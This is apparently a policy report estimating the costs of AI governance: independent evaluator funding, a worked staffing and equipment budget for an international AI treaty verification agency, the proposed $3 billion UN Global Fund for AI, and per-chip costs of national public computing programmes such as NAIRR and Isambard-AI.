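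The best arrangement is probably a compulsory fee that a public body collects from developers and uses to hire evaluators. Developers could not then choose a lenient evaluator or threaten to take their business elsewhere. The public body would need several qualified organisations to choose from. There is already some competition, since Britain's institute received 18 bids when it sought a partner for work on cyber and autonomous abilities, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office asked experts what independence and qualifications it should expect of outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

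A compulsory fee would not give evaluators the information they need. Anthropic was not paying METR for its assessment, but it could still decide which evidence METR published. A law that set out what developers must show evaluators, and what evaluators may publish, would make evaluators less dependent on developers, whoever paid for the evaluation.

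## What it would cost to verify an AI treaty

To verify an AI treaty, an agency would have to check where AI chips are and what they are running, sometimes at sites whose owners would prefer to hide it. No published estimate seems to cover the full cost of such an agency. This report's own calculation, below, puts it at about $222 million a year for a narrow agreement on the largest data centres and about $3 billion a year for a broad one covering nearly all AI chips.

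### What the agency would have to do

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. That is about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

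A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checks, with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use, controlling research and combining information. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have an International Superintelligence Agency do most of this work itself. Neither version includes a budget or a headcount.

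*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concentrates on whether verification is possible. It concludes that, with a serious effort, governments could be able to verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre that all sides had checked and trusted to run sensitive computations.

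| Task | Main work | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Checking declarations, watching chips move between sites | Declared sites and shipments |
| Chip use | Inspectors on site, cameras, power and network measurements | Sites, and inspectors and devices at each |
| Chip production | Following new chips from factory to data centre | Factories |
| Research checks | Interviewing researchers, placing auditors in organisations | Researchers and organisations |
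| Challenge inspections | Visiting suspected sites at short notice | Inspections per year |
| Information | Combining satellite images, sales records and tip-offs | Analysts |

The register would list every chip in a declared cluster, but the cost of checking it depends mostly on the number of sites. For a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of a site's chips are missing, inspectors need to check a random sample of about 300, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. At ten minutes a chip, that takes 50 hours per site.

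Inspectors need to do more than read serial numbers. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved passing inspections with dummy servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) advises inspectors to test that equipment works and to look for signs of tampering, which would make each check slower.

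Challenge inspections would cost much less than permanent monitoring. Under both MIRI drafts, a country would have to accept at most 20 a year. If each inspection took ten people four weeks, including preparation and a report, 20 would occupy about 18 people for a year. They would cost $6.4 million at the all-in rate of $350,000 per staff member per year that the Institute for Progress uses for the American testing centre.

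Research checks are meant to find people who are developing better algorithms. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from banned research. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. If two interviewers spent a day with each employee once a year, the agency would need about 45 interviewers. Extending the interviews to the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would take more than 630 interviewers.

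### What existing inspectorates suggest

Earlier arms control treaties offer some guidance on staffing. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares this with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

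Based on its figures, the IAEA carries out little more than two verification activities per facility a year. Between visits, it relies on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Seals can show whether anyone has opened a uranium container or removed chips from a server rack, but not what the chips are computing, so an AI agency would need either more inspectors per site or better instruments.

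In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other directly. They propose a new AI inspectorate that would rely first on continuous monitoring and make visits when something looks wrong, but they do not estimate its cost. They also report that inspectors at the two existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

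The closest official figure is the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for the US Bureau of Industry and Security for fiscal 2027. The bureau has a much wider job, enforcing export controls on all goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald think even this sum would not give the bureau all the resources it needs, and they favour methods that exporters and private auditors could carry out.

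### A worked budget

The calculation multiplies the number of sites by the number of inspectors at each and by the full cost of employing each inspector, then adds the cost of analysts, headquarters and equipment. The site counts are assumptions based on a count of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites 2025 data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and located facilities holding 15% of them, or about 3 million.

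The narrow agreement covers the largest sites. If they hold an average of 100,000 chips each, 3 million chips would fill 30 sites. The broad agreement covers nearly all 20.2 million chips, after owners have moved small clusters into larger facilities as the MIRI drafts require. At an average of 10,000 chips per site, it would cover about 2,000 sites. The world has more chips now, so both counts are probably too low unless most of the new chips went into existing sites.

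The other assumptions are:

- **Inspectors.** A large site has two posts that inspectors staff day and night. One post takes five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,760, so each site needs ten. In the broad agreement each site has two resident inspectors, as American nuclear power plants do.
- **Chip factories.** The broad agreement covers 20 plants that make, package or assemble chips, with 30 inspectors each, as at Votkinsk.
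- **Research.** The broad agreement has 50 interviewers and places two auditors in each of 50 organisations.
- **Headquarters.** There are 60 analysts in the narrow case and 250 in the broad one, and one support post for every six other staff. Travel and secure premises add 10% to staff costs.
- **Equipment.** Cameras, meters and network devices cost $10 million at a large site and $2 million at an average site in the broad agreement, and last five years.

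| | Narrow agreement | Broad agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 30 | 2,000 |
| Data-centre inspectors | 300 | 4,000 |
| Factory inspectors | None | 600 |
| Auditors and interviewers | None | 150 |
| Analysts | 60 | 250 |
| Support staff | 60 | 833 |
| All staff | 420 | 5,833 |
| Staff cost at $350,000 each | $147 million | $2,042 million |
| Travel and secure premises | $15 million | $204 million |
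| Equipment, per year | $60 million | $800 million |
| Total per year | $222 million | $3,046 million |

The narrow agency's cost falls within Curl's range of $50 million to $500 million for standards enforcement. The broad agency would cost six times the top of that range and need almost 14 times as many staff as the narrow one. Most of its staff would visit buildings far smaller than the ones where companies train frontier models.

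If each agency bought all its equipment upfront and was fully staffed from the start, the narrow one would spend about $462 million in its first year and the broad one about $6.2 billion. Neither total includes the trusted data centre in the Oxford proposal. If that centre had 1,000 H100s, the chips would add about $6 million a year over five years, not including the cost of the building and electricity.

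A real agency would grow more slowly than this. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but governments agreed on its inspection model only in the early 1970s, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The MIRI timetable is much faster, with authorities starting to monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. No new organisation could recruit and train thousands of inspectors in that time, so governments would have to lend most of them.

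### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The lower staff cost is the $130,000 salary of the best-paid IAEA inspectors multiplied by 1.8, the Institute for Progress's ratio of all-in cost to salary. The higher one assumes doubled salaries, as in the earlier calculation for the American testing centre.

| Assumption changed | Values, narrow | Total, narrow | Values, broad | Total, broad |
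|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 15 to 60 | $124–416 million | 1,000 to 4,000 | $1.7–5.6 billion |
| Inspectors per site | 2 to 30 | $114–491 million | 0.5 to 10 | $1.7–10.2 billion |
| All-in staff cost | $234,000 to $547,000 | $168–313 million | $234,000 to $547,000 | $2.3–4.3 billion |
| Equipment per site | $5–20 million | $192–282 million | $1–4 million | $2.6–3.8 billion |

The number of sites and the number of inspectors at each have the largest effect on the total cost. Pay would matter as much if every inspector had to be a machine-learning engineer, but most of the work at a data centre is counting hardware, reading meters and checking the cameras for tampering. Raising the all-in cost of the narrow agency's 60 analysts alone to $900,000 each would add $36 million.

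Half an inspector per site means periodic visits. Four week-long visits a year by a team of three, with as much time again for travel and reports, take about half of one person's working year for each site. This is roughly how the IAEA works. The upper figure of 30 inspectors comes from a treaty whose parties trusted each other so little that they watched a factory gate around the clock. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the later New START treaty between the United States and Russia dropped continuous monitoring of missile factories, perhaps because of the expense and because trust had improved.

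Engineers cannot settle how many inspectors are enough. During talks on a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the number of inspections, and each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, according to War on the Rocks. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. AI negotiators could similarly reduce the cost of verification by leaving out small computing clusters, but they would have to accept the risk that someone used them.

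### Why a narrow agreement may not stay narrow

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and protecting companies' trade secrets. This is practical because large sites are few, easy to find and able to train a dangerous model soonest. A developer with 100,000 H100s could reach MIRI's threshold for a banned training run in under three hours, while one with 16 H100s would need two years.

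A fixed limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, an agreement that began with sites of 100,000 chips would have to cover sites of about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. Its threshold would then be close to the size of the average site in the broad agreement, and the agency would need a budget closer to $3 billion than to $222 million.

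This is the main reason the MIRI drafts restrict research as well as chips. In the worked budget, the 150 auditors and interviewers cost about $67 million a year, including their share of support staff, travel and premises. They would save the agency far more than that if they stopped algorithms from improving. It is doubtful that they could, because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, and a small group with ordinary computers might make an important advance. Restricting research would also prevent useful discoveries, not just dangerous ones, and no agency budget includes that large loss.

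Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and argue that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as the threshold falls. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, between hundreds of thousands and several million have no known owner.

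If one million of those chips were in clusters of 17, just above the MIRI threshold, an agency would have to find almost 59,000 clusters. The worked budget includes analysts to look for them but no money for a search on that scale. The agency could spend almost any amount on such a search and still be unsure that it had found everything, so the broad total of $3 billion is the cost of monitoring chips whose location the agency already knows.

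### Whether equipment can replace inspectors

Physical inspection is the only thorough method that is ready now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Most of the technical methods it examines would need years of research before they could be used.

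If equipment allowed the narrow agency to keep two inspectors at each site instead of ten, the agency would save $108 million a year. It could then spend up to $18 million more on equipment at each site every five years without exceeding its original budget. Under the broad agreement, replacing the two resident inspectors at each site with periodic visits would save $1.3 billion a year, enough to cover about $3.4 million of extra equipment per site.

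Whether equipment is cheaper depends on where it is installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world so that both sides can check it later. A site needs very few of these devices, however many chips it has. But a developer could still train a model entirely inside the data centre, so inspectors would also need to check the recorded traffic against what the operator says the chips were doing.

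Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and control what the chip does, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. At an assumed $500 each, fitting 3 million chips would cost $1.5 billion, or $300 million a year over five years, which alone is more than the narrow agency's whole budget. Fitting 20 million chips would cost $2 billion a year over the same period.

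Development may take longer for an agreement between rivals, because each side would have to trust devices that the other might have helped to design. Scher and colleagues think two to five years is the most relevant estimate for on-chip monitoring that could withstand a capable government. Work on recording network traffic is also at an early stage. Naci Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that interest was growing in small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts, but researchers were still deciding on plans for them.

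Some cheaper methods could be ready sooner if the agency accepted less certainty. Avellar and Grunewald consider several that could start within about a year. A trusted server can measure how long a chip takes to answer a message, which gives an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. This costs relatively little and can run almost continuously, but it works only once the chips are running, so it would not detect a theft from a warehouse. An auditor can also direct a live video tour of a data centre from abroad. Such tours need fewer people than in-person visits, but the operator could stage them or use AI to fake the video.

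Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using remote checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This is close to the staffing in the cheapest version of the broad agreement, which assumes half an inspector per site. The approach suits export controls, where the aim is mainly to make smuggling harder and a few missed chips are tolerable. If governments feared that a single secret training run could end in disaster, they would probably insist on resident inspectors until they trusted the equipment completely.

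### What governments would do themselves

Much of the information would come from national intelligence services, which already have satellites, informants and the ability to intercept communications. Scher and colleagues want the Coalition Technical Body to set standards, receive declarations and combine what governments send it, not to build a rival service. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, and the body would have to give both countries everything it learned.

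If governments supplied all the inspectors and equipment for the narrow agreement, the agency would need only its 60 analysts, ten support staff, travel and premises, which would cost about $27 million a year. The other $195 million would move to national budgets. The number of inspectors would not have to rise, because an American and a Chinese inspector could fill the two posts at each site, but both countries would want their own analysts.

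Monitoring public sources would take little of the analysts' time. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an IAEA database that automatically collects news, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear technology. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day sorting the results. Even at an hour a day each, 60 analysts would spend less time on this than eight full-time employees work. Krawec recommends that independent researchers create a similar database for AI now, since this would need no treaty and no permission from governments or companies.

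The countries being inspected have costs too. During the START nuclear treaties, an American agency trained inspectors for visits to Russia and escorted Russian inspectors around American sites. If every inspector on duty under the narrow agreement needed an escort, the host countries would have to employ another 300 people, at $105 million a year. The host countries might also have to move or shield secret equipment before each visit.

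If verification relied on national intelligence, countries with little of it would have to accept what the United States and China told them, or pay for an agency that could check independently. In the earlier of the two MIRI drafts, all members pay assessed contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, and a 15-member council oversees the agency. In the later one, only members of the Executive Council pay, and at first these are the United States and China.

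An equal split would cost each country $111 million a year for the narrow agreement and $1.5 billion for the broad one. Both can afford either amount. However, the council adopts the budget by consensus, so either country could weaken the inspections by refusing to approve the money, without openly breaking the agreement.

### What operators would lose

Governments could also charge data-centre operators. A fee covering the whole narrow budget would be about $7.4 million a year per site. At the price MIRI gives for H100s, 100,000 of them cost about $3.1 billion, or $625 million a year over five years, so the fee would add a little over 1% to the yearly chip cost of a site that size. Under the broad agreement, the fee would be $1.5 million a year per site, or about 2.4% of the yearly cost of 10,000 chips.

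Operators would have other expenses, whoever funded the agency. They would have to keep inventories, report their chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into someone else's building and use them remotely. Krawec proposes confidential reports listing processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment as well as AI chips, but thinks they would be hard to introduce without an agency that could demand them.

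The largest cost to operators could be lost computing capacity. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of connections between chips, so that a data centre can run existing models but cannot easily train new ones. They would also allow limits on how fast chips calculate. If such measures reduced the useful capacity of the 30 largest sites by only 1%, the loss would be worth about $188 million a year, almost as much as the narrow agency's budget. A 1% loss across all 20 million chips would be worth $1.25 billion a year.

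The MIRI drafts go further by requiring operators to switch off chips when inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing. Inspectors would then keep checking that they stayed off. Idling one large site would waste $625 million of chips a year, nearly three times the narrow agency's budget. Ten inspectors at that site would cost $3.5 million. If more inspectors could establish what the chips were doing, operators would have a strong financial reason to pay for them.

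## The proposed $3 billion UN fund for AI capacity

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI to help the countries with the least AI capacity get computing power, data and trained people. At the India AI summit in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion. That would be about $33 million each if shared equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable. By late November 2026, nobody seemed to have publicly pledged any of it.

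### Where the figure comes from

The UN AI Advisory Body recommended a global fund in September 2024. That month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to fund AI capacity through voluntary contributions, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. His report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposes an "initial commitment" of $1 billion to $3 billion to support a group of countries for two to four years.

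By the India summit, the range had narrowed to a single figure. In *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, Guterres said, "Our target is 3 billion US dollars," but he did not specify a period. The $3 billion is therefore an initial capitalisation the UN hopes to raise, and it is the most ambitious version of the original proposal.

Spending $3 billion over two to four years would come to $750 million to $1.5 billion a year. The lower figure of $1 billion would come to $250 million to $500 million a year over the same period. Curl's range for sharing the benefits of AI starts at $1 billion a year, which the fund would reach if it spent $2 billion in two years or its full $3 billion target in three.

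### What the money would buy

The 2025 proposal sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, each with its own needs.

| Tier | What countries have | What they need to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, usually no national strategy | Basic compute, data and skills, the ability to reuse existing models, a strategy and a national AI centre |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Some compute in universities or government, first pilots in health, education and farming | More compute, better data rules, centres that specialise in important industries |
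| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or computing clusters, some start-ups | Larger infrastructure, money for start-ups, laws on privacy and accountability |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Stable power, advanced cloud services, wide use of AI | Advanced hardware and the skills to train large models |
| 4, "AI developers" | Their own large models and substantial compute | No basic support |

The fund would mainly move countries from tier 0 to tier 1 and help some progress towards tier 2. It would pay for what the United Nations calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity, enough for a country to adapt existing models and test them in public services. For most of these countries, that means a small amount of local compute supplemented by cloud services, which costs much less upfront than a national data centre.

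Other plans for the first stage are more expensive. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, divides the process into three stages and puts national data centres in the first. It also notes that the compute needed for a given ability is falling while the compute used for the most advanced models keeps rising. A fixed grant would therefore buy more useful AI each year, but the recipients would still fall further behind the leading companies.

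Countries could share some of the capacity. The 2025 proposal includes a scheme to match donated computing time, training and data with countries that ask for them. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has called for a single global computing facility, according to eTrade for all. Participants at an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of GPUs, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported.

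### How far $3 billion would go

The proposal gives neither a cost per country nor the number of countries in each tier, so readers cannot check how Guterres arrived at $1 billion to $3 billion. It does mention 92 vulnerable states (the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states) and says that most of the countries in the lowest two tiers will probably be among them.

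The table below divides the money equally among those 92 countries. It assumes that renting one Nvidia H100 costs $3 an hour, or $26,280 for a year of constant use. The last column assumes that a country spends 30% of its share on compute and the rest on staff, training, data and internet access.

| Size of fund | Per country per year | H100s if all the money goes on compute | H100s if 30% does |
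|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion over four years | $2.7 million | 103 | 31 |
| $1 billion over two years | $5.4 million | 207 | 62 |
| $3 billion over four years | $8.2 million | 310 | 93 |
| $3 billion over two years | $16.3 million | 620 | 186 |

Each country could rent about 140 chips at $2 an hour, or about 70 at $4. With 93 H100s, researchers could fine-tune existing models for local languages and run them for public services, but they could not compete with the leading developers. All 92 countries together would have about 8,600 chips, less than a tenth of the 100,000 assumed for one large site in the verification budget above.

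How much each country would receive depends on how many qualify. The United Nations cites an index in which 59% of member states, or about 114, had no national AI strategy in 2024. If all of them qualified, $3 billion would provide about $26 million each. If the fund instead started with 30 countries, each would get $100 million, but the other vulnerable countries would have to wait for another round of fundraising.

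An equal split follows from the proposal's assumption that every country needs a similar minimum capacity. That may be true of a national strategy or a small AI centre, but training and computing needs grow with population. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would receive more than $3,000 per person, while Ethiopia, with more than 130 million, would receive about 25 cents. Very small countries could hardly keep 93 chips busy, so regional pools would suit them better. If every country used its chips 40% of the time, a shared pool used 80% of the time could do the same work with half as many.

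It is also unclear what happens when the grants end. Guterres suggests a time-limited fund with an exit strategy, and expects countries in tier 1 to qualify more easily for development loans. But he also acknowledges that returns in tiers 0 and 1 are often too low to attract enough private investment. To keep renting 93 H100s, a country would need $2.4 million a year from its own budget or another donor.

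### Who is supposed to pay

Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money as voluntary contributions. Development banks could add loans, but recipients would have to repay them, so the fund would be worth less to recipients than its total. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipient representatives would guide the fund, and independent experts would assess each project. At an assumed rate of 8%, administration would cost $240 million, or $2.6 million of each country's share.

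Guterres also proposes several less common sources of money. One is for large technology companies to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, those transactions would have to total $6 trillion at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. Over four years, that is $1.5 trillion to $7.5 trillion a year. The proposal is modelled on an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would take about 23 years to reach its target. Airline passengers also have to pay the charge, whereas the technology companies could stop donating at any time.

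Another option is to sell bonds backed by long-term government pledges, as Gavi has done to pay for vaccines. The pledges to Gavi were legally binding and covered 10 to 20 years, and the bonds nearly doubled its funding in the first five years of their use. The United Nations considers such bonds particularly suitable for data centres, but they suit the buildings and power lines better than the chips. Chips may last only five years, so a donor could still be paying for the first set after the recipient country had replaced it twice.

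Debt relief is a third possibility. Creditors would cancel part of a country's debt if it spent an equal amount on AI. This would bring no cash into the fund, and a government that was failing to pay its creditors would have little to spend on AI.

The fund would probably link some payments to results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, or about $2.8 billion a year, so the AI fund's $3 billion target is close to one year of its spending. *Financial Performance as at 30th September 2025* (2026), published by the Global Fund, reports that the organisation had converted 83% of its pledges and was unsure of $1.7 billion. At the same rate, $3 billion in pledges to an AI fund would yield about $2.5 billion.

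### Slow progress towards a first pledge

Shortly after submitting the 2025 proposal, Guterres promised to begin consulting governments and potential funders soon, according to the United Nations. In India, he asked technology leaders for support, according to Malay Mail's *AI cannot be left to ‘whims of a few billionaires’* (2026). In Shanghai in July 2026, he announced that recommendations for the fund would follow soon. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN network on AI capacity, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Joining the network requires no payment into the fund.

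The fund was still a proposal at the Barbados summit on 23 November, and Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December (UN account carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). His successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the money.

The UN has little experience raising this much money for AI. Its digital office, ODET, had received about $4.4 million through one pooled fund over several years, and $3 billion is almost 700 times that amount. Even the UN's scientific panel, which costs far less to run, named only four donors in its first report.

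Guterres called the target "less than one percent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", which is true of any company with revenue above $300 billion. The four largest builders of data centres together plan to spend $3 billion every day and a half in 2026. The companies could afford to pay for the fund, but they have no obligation to, and some would probably rather donate their own cloud credits, which might later bring them customers.

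American politics makes it harder to raise money from governments. In September 2026, Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in a speech to the General Assembly, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a similar warning about global governance that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the Security Council. A fund for training and computing would not regulate American companies, but the administration may not care about that difference when the UN is asking for the money.

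Current AI, a partnership to support AI in the public interest, had a much better start. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments, 16% of its five-year goal of $2.5 billion. Its backers included the French government, several foundations, Google and Salesforce. The same share of the UN target would be $480 million, or about $5 million for each of the 92 countries. Current AI has an easier task, because it can support data and software that anyone may use instead of building something in every country.

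### Whether the computing would be used

The main argument for the fund is that private investors will not build basic capacity in countries where they expect low returns. Low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres in June 2025, according to the World Bank. Without local experts and some compute, these countries also struggle to check whether a model works safely in their languages, many of which AI still handles badly. Guterres said in Barbados that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

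Compute is of little use without electricity. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa averaged 87 blackouts a year, against one in North America, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*. The institute's *Delivering AI Impact* lists power, compute, weak data systems, and institutions not designed for digital services as the main constraints on many governments. If a country paid for 93 H100s around the clock but used them a quarter of the time, each GPU-hour it used would cost $12 instead of $3.

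Renting chips abroad by the hour avoids much of this waste. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and advises governments to weigh the costs of a domestic data centre case by case. Users would still need reliable power and internet access, and a foreign government or supplier could cut off their access to the chips. The United States temporarily restricted access to some advanced models in 2026, which gave other countries a reason to want compute at home. For a country in tier 0, however, paying for idle machines is probably a greater risk than losing access to rented ones.

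Training may be a better first use of the money. The United Nations praises a German programme that teaches officials about AI policy and reports that over 87% of its graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". That figure can't show how much the training helped, because governments that send officials on such a course are often already working on a strategy. Still, a course costs much less than a computing cluster and depends less on a reliable electricity supply.

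### Whether existing funds could do the job

Several development organisations already pay for similar work. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began carrying out their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries. An African summit in 2025 resolved to create its own $60 billion AI fund, although Guterres warned that several such announcements did not identify a funding source.

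The UN also has a Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund with a programme for digital projects. The UN AI Advisory Body found that existing UN funds had trouble raising private money, had little expertise in AI and did not always pay governments directly. The UN could correct the last two weaknesses by hiring specialists and changing the rules of an existing fund. A new fund would also have trouble raising private money, at least until it had a track record. It would compete with the older funds for contributions, a risk that the 2025 proposal acknowledges.

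A new fund would be most useful in countries that other programmes do not reach. Guterres counts 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that recent funding announcements might not cover, even if the $60 billion African fund reached every African country. Giving only those 48 states the same $33 million each would cost about $1.6 billion, a little over half the $3 billion target.

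## National public computing programmes as a price guide

Some governments already buy or rent AI chips for their researchers and companies to share, so their budgets can help estimate the cost of a facility shared by several countries. Over five years, each chip costs the public about $24,000 in India, where the government subsidises rented chips, and about $67,000 at Britain's Isambard-AI. The cost is about $164,000 at Horizon, an American machine whose budget also covers a large conventional supercomputer. Isambard-AI is the closest match for a joint AI facility because Britain bought it outright and built it mainly for AI.

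### The American plan and what followed

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) would cost $2.6 billion over six years, according to the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), although the yearly figures add up to $2.65 billion. Of that $2.65 billion, $2.25 billion was for organisations providing computing and other services, $370 million for a body to run the system and $30 million for outside evaluation. The plan also includes data and training, and would serve students, non-profits and small companies as well as researchers.

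Every two years, $750 million would go to a new group of providers for six years of service. The task force expected annual running costs to be at most 20% of the purchase price. At that maximum, equipment would take about 45% of each award and operation 55%. The $2.6 billion would buy more than six years of computing, because it includes the money to keep machines from the fifth and sixth years running long after the budget period.

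The first group would supply about a third of the full capacity, or 48 to 60 million hours a year on servers with four GPUs each. That takes 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs if none is ever idle. At the task force's rates, the group would cost $675 million over five years, or $25,000 to $31,000 per GPU. This per-GPU figure is too low for current chips. The task force based its estimate on what one agency spent on computing from 2016 to 2021, and part of the money was for data and training.

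The United States has funded only a small part of the plan. A pilot began in 2024, largely with donated computing. Nvidia contributed $30 million, most of it in computing time, and Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud credits, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*. The cloud company Voltage Park later gave one million hours on H100s, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF). At $3 an hour, that is worth $3 million.

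The House Science Committee passed a bill to establish NAIRR permanently, according to the committee's page on *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the House version would rely on donations from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations.

The NSF has funded parts of the plan. It awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre in San Diego, according to Hoke's *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (2026). The task force proposed about $60 million a year for the same kind of work, so the award would cover about seven months. Another $100 million will go to regional computing hubs, ten at first, according to Bennet's *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (2026). Together the two sums are about 5% of the $2.6 billion.

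The Horizon supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) has its own budget, but the NSF considers it a key part of the infrastructure the task force described. NSF's *Leadership-Class Computing Facility* gives a total project cost of $457.45 million and running costs of about $40 million a year. Building the facility and running it for five years would therefore cost about $657 million, or $164,000 for each of Horizon's 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, which were working by July 2026 according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). That money also pays for 8,000 conventional processors due by early 2027, a data archive, four partner centres and a visitor centre.

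### Isambard-AI in Britain

Britain's AI Research Resource consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and a smaller machine, Dawn, in Cambridge. The government has also announced £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*. Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build, and the government is providing £75 million for five years of running costs, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU and a conventional processor in one package, so building it and running it for five years costs about £55,000 per chip.

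When Britain announced Isambard-AI, £225 million was worth $273 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *21 ExaFLOP Isambard-AI Supercomputer Uses 5,448 GH200 Grace Hopper Superchips*. At that exchange rate, the five-year cost is $67,000 per chip, or $1.53 an hour if the chips run constantly. This is about half the $3 rental price assumed above for the UN fund, but the saving disappears if the chips are busy only half the time.

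The running budget of £15 million a year is less than 7% of the £225 million construction cost, while the American task force allowed 20%. At 20%, Isambard-AI would cost £83,000 per chip. The £225 million probably includes the modular data centre around the machine, because the university uses that figure for the whole facility. The shares of the running budget that go on electricity and support staff are unclear.

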